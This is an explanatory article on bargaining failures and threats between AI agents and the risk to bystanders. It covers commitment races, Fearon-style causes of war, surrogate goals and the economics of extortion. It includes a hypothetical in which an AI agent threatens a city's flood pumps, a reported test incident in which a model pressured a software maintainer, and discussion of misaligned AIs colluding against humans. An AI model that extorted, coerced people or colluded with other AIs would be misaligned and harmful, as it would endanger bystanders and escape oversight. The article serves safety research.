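# Conflict between AI systems and threats against bystander humans

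## What is the risk, and who could be hurt?

Research on conflict between AI systems examines what happens when systems acting for different people or pursuing their own goals negotiate over something they both want and fail to agree. Such a failure can badly harm the negotiators, and it can also harm people who had no part in the negotiation, either because a fight spills over or because one system threatens to hurt them to pressure the other. Most of the field's ideas come from game theory and Cold War studies of coercion, and much of the work still consists of models and arguments about systems that nobody has built.

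Suppose two AI agents need the same block of capacity in a data centre. One works for a trading firm, and the other for a relief organisation that built it to forecast floods and keep the residents of a low-lying city safe. The trading agent insists on 70% of the capacity. When the relief agent refuses, the trading agent says it has gained access to the city's flood pumps and will shut them down in the next storm unless it gets its share. Stopping the pumps would not in itself benefit the trading firm, and it would use up access that was hard to gain and expose the firm to prosecution.

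The 70% is a *demand*, the share of the disputed thing that a party insists on. The announcement is a *threat*, a statement that a party will do harm, usually at some loss to itself, unless the other side meets a demand. The trading agent is the *threatener*, and the relief agent, whose decision it is trying to change, is the *target*. The firm and the relief organisation are the *principals*, the people or organisations for whom the agents act. (An AI system that bargains for its own goals has no principal, or none whose wishes it follows.) The residents are *bystanders* because they have no part in the bargaining, though their houses would be flooded.

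A threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the American strategist Daniel Ellsberg (1968) listed four ways to make such a threat more believable. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he will lose if he doesn't follow through, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational, sometimes by actually being irrational. The first two are *commitments*, steps that bind a party's own later behaviour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, counts a step as a commitment if going back on it would be impossible or would leave the party significantly worse off. A commitment is *credible* if the other party can tell that it binds.

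Their historical example is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", an automated system that the Soviet Union meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. Making the system nearly irrevocable helped deter attacks, but it left little chance of stopping a launch once something had triggered it. An extortionist must also convince the victim that payment will prevent the harm, since otherwise there is no reason to pay. According to the survey, ransomware works better when the hacker can commit to restoring the data after payment. AI agents may be able to commit more easily than people can, both to carrying out a threat and to withholding the harm if paid. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) mentions one method, which is to hand the matter to a subagent bound to instructions that the other side can audit.

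### Three routes to harm

The residents in the example are *leverage*. The trading agent targets them only because the relief agent's goals include their safety. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) describes the same mechanism for an AI system that controls valuable resources and has learned its goals by inferring what humans prefer. Other AI systems might have reason to extort it, and they might then threaten to do whatever violates human preferences most effectively, such as killing people, provided they have the power to do it.

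People can also be *collateral damage*. If the two agents had fought over the data centre by attacking each other's power supply, they could have cut power to a hospital on the same grid and harmed patients whom neither was targeting. The most extreme case, which DiGiovanni mentions in passing, is a war between AIs that wipes out humanity.

The remaining victims are *principals whose own agent is coerced*. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob has handed some of his business decisions to an AI agent. Alice announces that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent gives in, Bob loses the market. If it refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she spends $100 and Bob's business suffers.

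What follows is mainly about leverage, which differs from collateral damage in a way that matters for prevention. Harm that merely spills over from a fight serves neither side, so both might agree to avoid it if they could do so easily. Harm to people used as leverage gives the threat its force, so a threatener may have reason to make it large and visible. For the target, leverage is much like the coercion of Bob's agent, since in both cases the target stands to lose something it values, so a good deal of theory about coerced principals carries over. But the residents of the city, unlike Bob, did not choose to send an agent into the market and cannot instruct one to yield.

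In a short passage on coercion and extortion, Hammond and colleagues distinguish threats by who receives them. Advanced AI systems might threaten humans directly, for instance with the release of private information extracted by AI surveillance tools. They might also threaten AI systems that work for humans, for instance by hacking them to limit their resources or capacity to operate. Hammond and colleagues warn that if offensive cyber capabilities grow without a matching growth in defence, this kind of conflict could require fewer resources and become more widespread, and perhaps harder to detect. Threats against bystanders do not fit neatly into either category, because an AI system receives the threat but humans bear the harm. The passage is a forecast, and its accompanying case study concerns escalation in simulated military crises, not extortion.

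### How to read a payoff table

Game theorists write a dispute like the one over the data centre as a table. This one leaves out the threat against the city for now. Each agent either insists on 70% of the capacity or gives way. If only one insists, it gets 70% and the other gets 30%. If both give way, they split the capacity evenly. If both insist, they fight and put the data centre out of use. The numbers are invented, and the trading agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

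| | Relief agent insists | Relief agent gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Trading agent insists** | 0, 0 | 70, 30 |
| **Trading agent gives way** | 30, 70 | 50, 50 |

In the table, if the relief agent insists, the trading agent gets 0 by insisting and 30 by giving way, so it does better to give way. If the relief agent gives way, the trading agent gets 70 by insisting and 50 by giving way, so it does better to insist. The same holds with the roles exchanged. Each agent does best by doing the opposite of what the other does, which makes this a game of Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The two outcomes in which exactly one agent insists are *Nash equilibria*, meaning that neither agent could gain by changing only its own choice. Each agent prefers the equilibrium in which it insists and the other gives way.

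When an agent cannot see the other's choice, its best option depends on the probability *p* that it thinks the other will insist. Insisting yields 70 × (1 − *p*) on average, and giving way yields 30*p* + 50 × (1 − *p*), or 50 − 20*p*, so insisting is better when *p* is below 0.4. If an agent can credibly commit itself to insisting, its opponent will set *p* to 1 and give way, and the agent will get 70. If both agents commit themselves before either has seen what the other did, both insist and get nothing, as in the top left cell. This is one of several ways capable bargainers can end up fighting.

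A *Pareto improvement* leaves no party worse off and at least one better off. Moving from the top left cell to any other is a Pareto improvement, but moving from an even split to a 70–30 split is not, because the relief agent loses. In bargaining, *conflict* is the costly outcome when demands are incompatible or somebody carries out a threat. Hammond and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any outcome from which a Pareto improvement was possible when the parties' interests partly overlap and partly clash. Their definition includes the exhaustion of a shared fishery.

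The table has no payoff for the city's residents. Their safety affects the calculation only through the relief agent's payoff, and only as much as that agent values it. A deal can therefore be a Pareto improvement for the two agents and still leave bystanders worse off if neither agent protects them.

### What counts as bargaining

Researchers on AI conflict use "bargaining" in the economist Thomas Schelling's broad sense, which covers far more than haggling over prices. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) applies the word to any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from algorithmic trading and lawsuits to diplomacy between national AI projects. Two AI systems might bargain over how to allocate computing capacity among several stakeholders, the terms of a legal settlement, or what an AI should receive for its labour. They might also bargain over the written specification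 of values and conduct for a successor that their developers train jointly. The stakes are higher in that case because the specification could govern the successor's behaviour long after the negotiation ends.

In the model, each side states what it demands or offers and what it will do if the talks fail. It might walk away from the resource or start a fight. Bargaining ends when the demands are compatible or when both sides have locked in incompatible ones. A threat is a statement about what happens if the talks fail, so it is part of the bargaining.

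Threats can be hard to tell from ordinary offers. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats are feasible, distinguishes them by comparing each with a default, which is roughly what each agent would have done if it had simply pursued its own interests. Trade makes both agents better off than the default. Extortion threatens to make the target worse off than the default unless it hands something over. Retaliation hurts both sides, but only in response to an uncooperative or harmful act. If the trading firm had been running the flood pumps under a contract that was about to lapse, and its agent had asked the relief agent for computing capacity in return for renewing it, that would have been a hard commercial offer rather than extortion.

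The payoffs alone do not show whether an interaction is extortion or trade, because in both cases the two sides bargain over a payment that leaves each better off than if the talks fail. The default is not always clear either. The essay raises the awkward case of a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency. If the default is what a pure egoist would do, such a law is technically extortion, yet most people would still want it. This difficulty becomes practical when someone tries to build an AI system that responds differently to threats and offers.

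### Where the research came from

Schelling and Ellsberg were both writing about threats made by humans. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* appeared in 1960. In the preface to a later edition, Schelling (1980) recalled that he had hoped to help establish a field then variously called the theory of bargaining, conflict or strategy. Ellsberg gave *The theory and practice of blackmail* as a public lecture in 1959, the first in a series on the art of coercion, and the RAND Corporation issued it as a paper nine years later.

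The application to AI grew out of concern about *s-risks*, which are risks of suffering on a very large scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that works on reducing s-risks, defines them as risks of "cosmically significant" amounts of suffering, meaning significant relative to the suffering one should expect in the future. S-risks could come from malevolence, accidents or conflict. CLR judged those from conflict to be among the most important, tractable and neglected, and it singled out threats against altruistic values. This is presumably because anyone who wants to hurt an agent that values the welfare of others has to hurt those others, and an agent that cares about very many beings gives an attacker many potential victims.

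CLR gave no estimate of how likely any of this is, and readers of its announcement disagreed about how much priority it deserved. A commentator writing for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, agreed that it should be a priority for people who think preventing suffering far outweighs everything else. An AI indifferent to humans might have reason to get rid of them but would have little reason to make them suffer, so conflict and carried-out threats looked like the most plausible causes of large-scale suffering. For people with other values, the commentator ranked other technical work higher, because an indifferent AI seemed a more likely danger and one that such work could address more directly. Another reader doubted that conflict deserved special attention even given CLR's own aims. A civilisation spread between galaxies that used 0.01% of its resources to run simulations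 containing suffering would have met the definition CLR was then using, even if no one made any threats.

The first remedy designed for the problem was surrogate goals, which are goals added to an agent to draw threats away from what it really values. The idea predates most of this discussion. Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Baumann named the idea in his 2017 post and wrote a second post in 2018 on the obstacles to putting it into practice. Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, made the idea part of a wider programme for CLR. Its questions included how AI systems might make commitments credible, how human overseers would behave in negotiations between humans and AIs, and what researchers could already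 learn from the systems of the day.

A 2025 survey by Hammond and colleagues included extortion in a general catalogue of multi-agent risks, alongside collusion between pricing algorithms and accidents in automated markets. The Cooperative AI Foundation has since argued, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), that recent incidents bear out the survey's warnings. In one of them, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted a real attack on a software supply chain during cybersecurity testing by pressuring the maintainer of an open-source project. This is close enough to the risk discussed here to be worrying, but the maintainer was the target, not a bystander threatened in a dispute between two AIs.

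CLR published its current agenda, written by DiGiovanni, in April 2026, after a February workshop on what AI companies might do. The agenda covers changes to the way parties bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to adopt such changes by default, but still thinks the work is worth doing because early systems, or the people overseeing them, might rule out the option by mistake.

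## Why would capable AIs fight when a deal would leave both better off?

Suppose Alice and Bob, who could be states, firms or AI agents, dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking the whole prize and loses 20 whoever wins, so fighting is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each on average. Any split from 30–70 to 70–30 gives both at least 30 and is therefore a Pareto improvement on fighting. If both sides can work this out, it is hard to see why they would ever fight.

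The room for a deal comes entirely from the losses that fighting would cause Alice and Bob. Their expected payoffs from a fight add up to 60, which leaves 40 to share, because fighting would cause each of them a loss of 20. Harm to bystanders would widen the range of possible deals only if Alice or Bob cared about it.

The political scientist James Fearon addressed this puzzle for states in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), concluding that rational states fight for essentially two reasons. They may have private information about their strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit credibly to a bargain that both would prefer. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) applied this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, and added a third cause, failure to coordinate on one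 of the available deals. Clifton argues informally that, apart from a few implausible cases, these three causes cover every way that agents who maximise their expected payoff can end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them. Agents that do not mind conflict need separate treatment.

### Secrets, broken promises and spite

Alice may be stronger than Bob realises. Suppose she has a secret weapon and expects to win 95% of the time, so that a fight is worth 95 − 20 = 75 to her. Bob still thinks the odds are even and wants at least 30. Together they want 105 out of 100, so no split works. A smaller disagreement would not rule out a deal, because avoiding a fight saves each side 20. Some split works as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 140%. If each side would lose only 5 by fighting, the limit would be 110%.

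Alice could tell Bob about the weapon, but he has little reason to believe her, because she would gain by making the same claim if she had no weapon. Showing him the weapon might help him build a defence.

Bob may also risk this fight knowingly. Suppose he knows that Alice is either strong, in which case she wins 95% of the time and will accept no less than 75, or ordinary, in which case she wins half the time and will accept no less than 30. If he offers 75, she accepts either way and he keeps 25. If he offers 30, he keeps 70 if she is ordinary, but if she is strong, she refuses and they fight, which gives him 5 − 20 = −15 on average. When the probability that she is strong is *s*, the low offer gives him an average of 70 × (1 − *s*) − 15*s*, or 70 − 85*s*, which is more than 25 as long as *s* is below about 0.53. So if Bob thinks Alice is probably ordinary, he will make the low offer, even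 though it sometimes leads to war.

Even with no secrets, Bob may turn down a fair split because he cannot trust Alice to keep to it. Suppose a prize pays 100 a year for three years, and whoever wins a fight keeps all of it from then on. Each side has an even chance of winning now, and fighting costs each of them 20. Fighting now is therefore worth 150 − 20 = 130 to each side, while an even split every year would be worth 150. But Alice is growing stronger, and from next year she would win 95% of the time. Bob would then expect 0.05 × 200 − 20 = −10 from a fight, so he would do better to let her take everything. That means a peace deal now is worth at most 100 to him, which is the whole of this year's payment. He attacks because he expects 130 from fighting, although both sides would have done better with the even split. He would have had no reason to attack if Alice could have bound herself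 to keep sharing.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that shifts of this kind could be a major cause of war between AIs and humans, because AI capabilities may rise quickly and in jumps. Gradual shifts are easier to handle because the two sides can keep adjusting their bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies similar reasoning to states and finds a significant risk that one will attack before a rival develops superintelligent AI. The argument needs only two parties and a jump in strength, so it should also apply to conflict between AIs. Some bargains themselves shift power. One of Goldstein's examples is a bargain over an AI's right to improve itself, where even a limited concession gives the AI some power. The computing capacity that the trading agent and the relief agent both want could also shift power if the winner could use it to become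 more capable.

A prize that cannot be divided raises the same difficulty. Clifton gives the example of two countries that both claim a holy site. They could draw lots for it, but the loser would have no reason to concede unless something bound it to honour the result.

All of this assumes that both sides would rather not fight. Suppose instead that each is spiteful and counts every unit the other receives as a loss of half a unit to itself. A fight leaves each with 30 on average, which is now worth 30 − 15 = 15 to Alice. A split that gives her 40 and Bob 60 is worth only 40 − 30 = 10 to her, so she would rather fight. Each needs a little over 43 to settle, which shrinks the range of acceptable splits from 40 units wide to about 13. If each counted the other's units as a full loss instead of half, both would accept only an even split.

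Clifton considers the extreme cases unlikely, such as an agent that only wants to make another worse off, or one that would rather punish its counterpart forever than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Milder versions are more worrying because they narrow the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. With a range of 13 instead of 40, a much smaller disagreement about who would win is enough to start a fight. Such preferences could arise by accident, for instance if developers select AI systems for beating their rivals instead of for doing well.

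### What disclosure and verification could fix

AIs may be much better than states at proving things about themselves. Alice could make a copy of herself and let Bob inspect it until he was satisfied. Clifton suggests that if this would expose a weakness, the two sides could let copies inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires. In the example of the secret weapon, the copies would report that Alice wins 95% of the time without revealing how the weapon works. Bob would then expect −15 from a fight, so he would rather settle for 20.

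Bob can sometimes learn how strong Alice is just from whether she offers proof. If a strong Alice can prove her strength without any downside, she will, so Bob can conclude from her silence that she is ordinary. Economists call this unravelling. It fails when the proof also reveals something Alice wants to keep secret, which is why the copies would have to reveal information selectively.

AIs could also make binding promises. Two of them might jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, then hand over their resources to it. Neither AI would then have to fear that the other will break the treaty later, because the successor would control the resources of both.

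Clifton gives three reasons why AIs might fight anyway. First, building a more transparent successor takes time, and an AI that stops to do it could fall behind its rivals. Second, early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can redesign themselves or inspect others. Third, some facts may be impossible to disclose. If learning how willing a very complex system is to fight requires computationally intensive simulations of it in many situations, the answer may be impossible to summarise or check. The first two reasons concern a transitional period, but serious harm could happen during it.

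Goldstein adds that the chances of victory would be hard to estimate because AI benchmark scores do not translate into them, nobody has fought such a war before, and AI systems often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. Goldstein is writing about humans judging AIs, but one AI judging another would face the same problems unless it had much better tools for inspection.

Clifton warns that a modest improvement in credibility could increase total losses by encouraging agents to commit to carrying out threats more often, even if perfect credibility and disclosure would remove these causes of conflict. Nobody has shown that there is a point past which further progress would reduce losses, or where it would be.

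Clifton explains a theorem about agents that have no secrets, can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, and can settle matters by a shared lottery. Such agents can reach any efficient outcome that is better for each than what it could guarantee itself alone, and each such outcome is an equilibrium. This is less reassuring than it may seem, because in the dispute over the prize of 100, a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split both qualify, and the theorem gives Alice and Bob no way to choose between them.

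### Incompatible demands

Suppose Alice and Bob have no secrets from each other and can make fully binding promises. Before seeing what the other does, each locks in a demand for either 60 or 40 of the prize. If both lock in 60, they fight, and each gets 30 on average, as before. If both lock in 40, each gets 40 and the rest goes unclaimed. Alice's payoff comes first.

| | Bob locks in 60 | Bob locks in 40 |
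|---|---|---|
| **Alice locks in 60** | 30, 30 | 60, 40 |
| **Alice locks in 40** | 40, 60 | 40, 40 |

Suppose Alice thinks Bob will lock in 60 with probability *q*. Locking in 40 gives her 40 whatever he does. Locking in 60 gives her 30*q* + 60 × (1 − *q*), or 60 − 30*q*, on average, which is more than 40 whenever *q* is below 2/3. The same holds for Bob. If each thinks there is an even chance that the other will lock in 60, each expects an average of 45 from locking in 60, so both do it and get 30.

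Each agent calculated correctly and took a gamble that looked good given what it believed, but both regret the outcome. The threshold falls to 1/2 if Alice and Bob would share the unclaimed 20 after two modest demands. In the original table, it would be 1/3 if a fight left both with nothing. A more destructive fight makes aggression less attractive, but an agent that is confident enough that the other will give way will still take the gamble.

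Greater honesty or firmer promises would not prevent this kind of conflict, because the agents end up fighting as a result of keeping their promises. Clifton concludes that agents will sometimes have to make commitments while uncertain about each other's, however good they become at disclosure. This cause of conflict is the most likely to persist among very capable AIs, so most recent theory focuses on it.

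### Commitment races

If committing first forces the other side to adapt, both sides have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes how this could go wrong among "consequentialists", which Kokotajlo defines narrowly as agents that look only at the expected results of their actions and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless it worries enough about its reputation, because the other side's bad behavior is in the past and doesn't change the agent's options. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards, and whoever commits first can do very well against them.

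Alice commits "first" if Bob learns of her commitment before making his own, even if she makes hers later in the day. An agent that has learned nothing about the others can still commit freely, so it has a reason to act before it learns or even thinks much. It also has a reason to wait, because a hasty commitment may be a bad one. Kokotajlo worries that the pressure to be first will lead agents to commit much sooner than would otherwise be wise.

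In Kokotajlo's main example, two AGIs each want to protect themselves from bullies. After thinking about game theory for a while, they modify themselves to severely punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

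Different ideas of a fair split can lead to very different divisions. Suppose there are 100 units of computing capacity, Alice can use all of them, and Bob can use only 50. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. The Nash solution gives each side 50, because 50 × 50 is the largest possible product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice about 67 and Bob about 33, which is two thirds of what each could have used. If Alice thinks the Kalai–Smorodinsky split is fair and Bob thinks the Nash split is, each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying. Both are committed to punishing bullying, so they fight, although neither set out to exploit the other.

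Human societies mostly function even though people make threats, but Kokotajlo offers several reasons why AIs might do worse. An AI could make a devastating commitment by changing its own code, whereas people can rarely bind themselves for life on a whim. Others may also find an AI's commitment easier to verify. Some AIs may be hard to retaliate against and less restrained by concern for their reputation. Kokotajlo recalls a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and asks what would have happened if she had been physically able to commit to it.

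Kokotajlo described the claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, and said he was not claiming that disastrous commitments were the default outcome. A later note on the post says it has stood the test of time, but the support for it is still an argument about how idealised agents would reason.

### Why not look first, or back down?

If Alice's demand were fixed, Bob could avoid a fight by checking it before making his own. In the 60/40 game, he would take 40 if she had locked in 60, and 60 if she had locked in 40. On average, that gives him 40*q* + 60 × (1 − *q*), or 60 − 20*q*, which is never worse than the 60 − 30*q* he would get from locking in 60 without looking.

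However, Alice's demand may not be fixed. In *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), DiGiovanni imagines that Alice has registered her bargaining procedure on a trusted server and can tell whether Bob has consulted it. If he has, he was probably planning to adapt to it, so she benefits from including an instruction to demand more from anyone who looks. Bob then gets 40 for certain if he looks, the same as he would get by locking in a demand for 40. Locking in 60 without looking is better whenever he thinks the chance of a clash is below 2/3.

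Bob might instead promise to back down only if their demands clash. He could adopt the rule "demand 60, but if that is incompatible with Alice's demand, accept 40". If Alice can read this rule, she knows she can demand 60 without risking a fight, so she has no reason to hold back. If Bob will always retreat far enough to avoid a fight and Alice can choose any number, she might demand 69, because the 31 left for Bob is still slightly better for him than fighting.

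DiGiovanni claims only that neither method guarantees peace, because each can leave the agent that uses it worse off, not that such agents must fight or that risking a fight is always rational. An agent that is averse enough to conflict will look first and accept a worse deal. The claim also leaves room for more careful arrangements. *Renegotiation programs*, for example, make the outcome of a clash less bad only if the other side has not raised its demand to take advantage of them. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarises a result in which agents sufficiently transparent to each other have their own reasons to avoid the very worst failures.

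### DiGiovanni's model of bargaining

In the games so far, each side made one choice between two numbers. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes a more realistic process in which two agents can think, learn and commit themselves bit by bit. The model centres on each agent's *program*, the full procedure it will use to bargain. A program can take the other agent's program as an input, so it can contain *conditional commitments*, which depend on what the other agent has committed to.

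In a simple example from DiGiovanni, Alice's program first tries to prove that Bob's program would eventually accept her demands if she stuck to them. If it can prove this, it demands everything. Otherwise it accepts no less than 50% and fights if they disagree. Alice's program therefore takes the whole prize from a program that always gives way, but fights one that insists on 60% for itself. The ability to read and respond to another program lets an agent be tough with some opponents and moderate with others, but does not make it peaceful.

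The model divides time at *T*, the first moment when both agents know which single program the other has committed to. After *T* the agents bargain, and their programs determine what each agent demands and what it does if talks fail. Most of the strategy comes before *T*, when each agent can take three kinds of action.

An agent can make a *partial commitment* that narrows down what it will do later, without choosing a complete program. For example, it might promise never to accept less than half, or leave the remaining decisions to a successor trained to reason in a particular way. A developer might write strong norms of impartiality into a specification that others can audit. Partial commitments let an agent secure some influence early and put off other decisions until it has thought more or developed better ways to bind itself.

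An agent can also open or close *information channels*, through which it learns what the other agent has committed to. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program that she cannot yet make credible. While she works on it, Bob might commit to a high demand in the hope that she will adapt. This only makes sense if he expects her to find out, so she might show him that she has closed her information channel until her program is ready. This protects her from pressure, but Bob may do the same for the same reason. If he does, each will choose a program without knowing the other's, as in the 60/40 game.

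Finally, an agent can prepare by thinking about strategy or developing new ways to make and verify commitments. These abilities can change over time, so an agent that waits may gain options it lacked at the start.

The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information, which rules out both of Fearon's causes and isolates any others. It includes only two agents, so reputation plays no explicit role, and it leaves out the choices of human developers. But it does not assume that the agents commit at the same time, maximise expected payoff, follow any particular decision theory or reach a Nash equilibrium.

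That last omission is unusual, since game theorists commonly predict that rational players will reach such an equilibrium. To reach one, each player must somehow have correct expectations about what the others will do. DiGiovanni argues that AI bargainers have a reason to avoid learning this. An agent that finds out what its rival will do before committing may end up in an equilibrium that suits the rival better. It may therefore prefer to commit to its program while it is still uncertain about the rival's.

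DiGiovanni doubts that capable agents could get good enough estimates by studying each other's past behaviour. Bob based his earlier decisions on beliefs about other agents that he has since revised. Most of those encounters were probably less important or took place under enforced rules. It is not clear how Alice should extrapolate from them to a single dispute with enormous stakes and nobody to enforce rules.

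Another reply is that rational agents can predict each other by examining their own reasoning. DiGiovanni thinks it more likely that rational agents would fall into several clusters that reason differently, and that only members of the same cluster could predict each other accurately by this method. People routinely depart from equilibrium even in games much simpler than these.

Reaching an equilibrium would not guarantee peace. In one equilibrium of the 60/40 game, each side locks in 60 with probability 2/3. Each side estimates the other's behaviour accurately and neither can do better by changing its own, yet they fight in four cases out of nine. Without the assumption of equilibrium, both sides may also be wrong about each other. The model then can't be used to predict how often AIs would fight, because that depends on their beliefs, about which there is little evidence. DiGiovanni expects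 that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and objects mainly to arguments that treat this as certain.

### Would superintelligent AIs solve the problem?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that the race is largely imaginary for artificial superintelligences (ASIs) that bargain by simulating each other. Such an AI comes under pressure only when it looks at what the other has committed to, so before looking it can take as long as it likes to choose a sensible commitment.

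Both sides could still choose badly, so the post also proposes a way to keep losses small when their demands overlap only slightly. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment triggers more, but the process settles with 47% for each side and 6% destroyed.

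The loss grows quickly with the overlap. By the same rule, two demands of 55% would leave each side with 35%. Two demands of 60% would leave each with 20%, which is worse than the fight in the earlier example. The proposal therefore depends on superintelligent agents guessing each other's demands quite well, and whether they can is the point in dispute.

The post's main argument may have a fatal flaw, which its author found within days. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any opponent that had made itself immovable *before* learning of the exception. Adding the exception seems to have no downside, since such an opponent could not have been responding to it. But if enough agents reason this way, making oneself immovable becomes advantageous after all, and agents again have a reason to race to do it first. The author now claims only that the rule could stop a small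 overlap from turning into a disaster.

The objection is about superintelligent AIs, whereas *The Commitment Races problem* is largely about what less capable systems might do before superintelligence. An agent that made an unbreakable commitment early would still be bound by it after becoming wise enough to regret it.

### Would a better decision theory remove it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure in AI safety research, has argued that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent's commitment. His example is a game in which two players divide $10 and both get nothing if they disagree. If the other player demands $6 and Yudkowsky considers $5 fair, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns the other player slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, which is less than they would have got by asking for $5. Committing earlier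 does not help, because Yudkowsky responds the same way whenever the demand was made.

Under this policy, Yudkowsky gets about $3.33 on average when faced with a demand for $6, less than the $4 he would get by giving in. He accepts the loss so that nobody profits by asking for too much. Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle such cases gracefully, but was less confident that the AGIs people actually build would be like this. Developers might build in textbook game theory, or a system might absorb it from its surroundings early on and get caught in a race before learning anything better. Kokotajlo was still fairly optimistic and expected AIs to be better than humans at cooperating, but treated the remaining risk as a priority.

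Wei Dai, who first described updateless decision theory and had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, was less sure that a good solution exists even in principle. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation, so it can hold firm without a separate act of commitment. But when two such agents meet, neither will let its demands depend on what it learns about the other, which puts them back in the 60/40 game. Yudkowsky himself acknowledged a basic structural problem that he did not know how to resolve.

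The disagreement is about whether the other side's demand responds to one's own policy. Refusing unfair offers deters an opponent who takes the refusal into account. It does not deter an opponent who locked in a high demand without looking at one's policy, perhaps for the same reason that Yudkowsky's agent refuses to yield. The two players may also differ about what is fair. If one sincerely believes that she deserves $6 of the $10, they will fail to reach a deal about one time in six, even though neither is trying to exploit the other.

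Sharing a decision theory might also help agents avoid conflict, if it made them reason so similarly that each could treat its own choice as settling the other's. If Bob knew that Alice would make whatever kind of demand he made, he would choose a fair one. But DiGiovanni argues that agents can share a theory and still apply it differently. They may model the dispute differently, have different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. Close copies of one AI system might be similar enough for this to work, but there is less reason to expect it of systems that rival developers built separately.

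### Would misaligned AIs unite against humans instead?

AIs whose goals conflict with those of humans might also avoid fighting each other because humans were a better target. They might communicate faster than people can follow, inspect each other's code and jointly build a successor that pursued a weighted mix of their goals. Humans could not take part in such a deal because they would have no way to check what they were agreeing to. People usually make this argument in response to proposals to control AIs by playing them off against each other. They compare humans to a tribal leader who tries to exploit the rivalry between two colonial powers and finds that the two understand each other far better than either understands him.

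Critics answer that colonial powers often fought each other, and that it sometimes mattered which one a tribe supported. AIs with unrelated goals would conflict with each other as well as with people, and those that partly shared human goals might side with humans.

The argument for an alliance is a serious problem for anyone who plans to rely on rivalry between AIs as a safeguard, but it gives much less reason to think that the AIs would stay at peace. Once they had won, they would have to divide what they had taken, and each would want the larger share. Building a joint successor would not settle this, because they would have to agree on how much weight to give each side's goals, and one could insist on 60%, just as it could when dividing anything else. They would also need to be able to verify each other's commitments at the outset, and Clifton thinks early systems may lack that ability.

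The argument also does not apply to AIs that serve their principals faithfully. The trading agent and the relief agent have no common enemy, and the better each represents its principal, the less reason it has to concede.

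## When does making a threat pay?

A bargainer who cannot get a better deal by insisting on one can try to make refusal worse for the other side. Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* examines when this works, using a simple example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press, and she says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

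The game has up to three stages and four possible endings. Alice decides whether to make the threat. If she does, Bob decides whether to give in. If he refuses, Alice decides whether to press the button.

| | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob gives in | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice does nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

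Suppose Alice has bound herself to press the button if Bob refuses, and thinks he will give in with probability *p*. The threat gains her $1,000 if he gives in and costs her $500 if he doesn't, so its average value to her in dollars is 1,000*p* − 500 × (1 − *p*), or 1,500*p* − 500. This is positive whenever *p* is above 1/3, so the threat can be worth making even if Bob will probably refuse. At *p* = 0.4, Alice gains $100 on average, but there is a 60% chance that Bob refuses and she presses the button, destroying $10,500.

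Bob may not know whether Alice is bound. If he thinks she will press the button with probability *e*, refusing costs him an average of 10,000*e* dollars and giving in costs him $1,000. Giving in is better for him when *e* is above 10%.

Alice can also choose how much to demand. If she demands *d* dollars, her threat pays if the probability that Bob gives in is above 500/(500 + *d*). Bob gains by giving in if the chance that she will press the button is above *d*/10,000.

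| Demand | Alice needs Bob to give in with probability above | Bob gains by giving in if he puts the chance of execution above |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 98% | 0.1% |
| $1,000 | 33% | 10% |
| $9,000 | 5% | 90% |

Bob will find a small demand hard to refuse, but it gains Alice barely enough to justify the risk of threatening him. A large demand is worth making even if it has little chance of success, but Bob will give in only if he is almost sure that Alice would carry out her threat.

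### Why Alice needs a commitment

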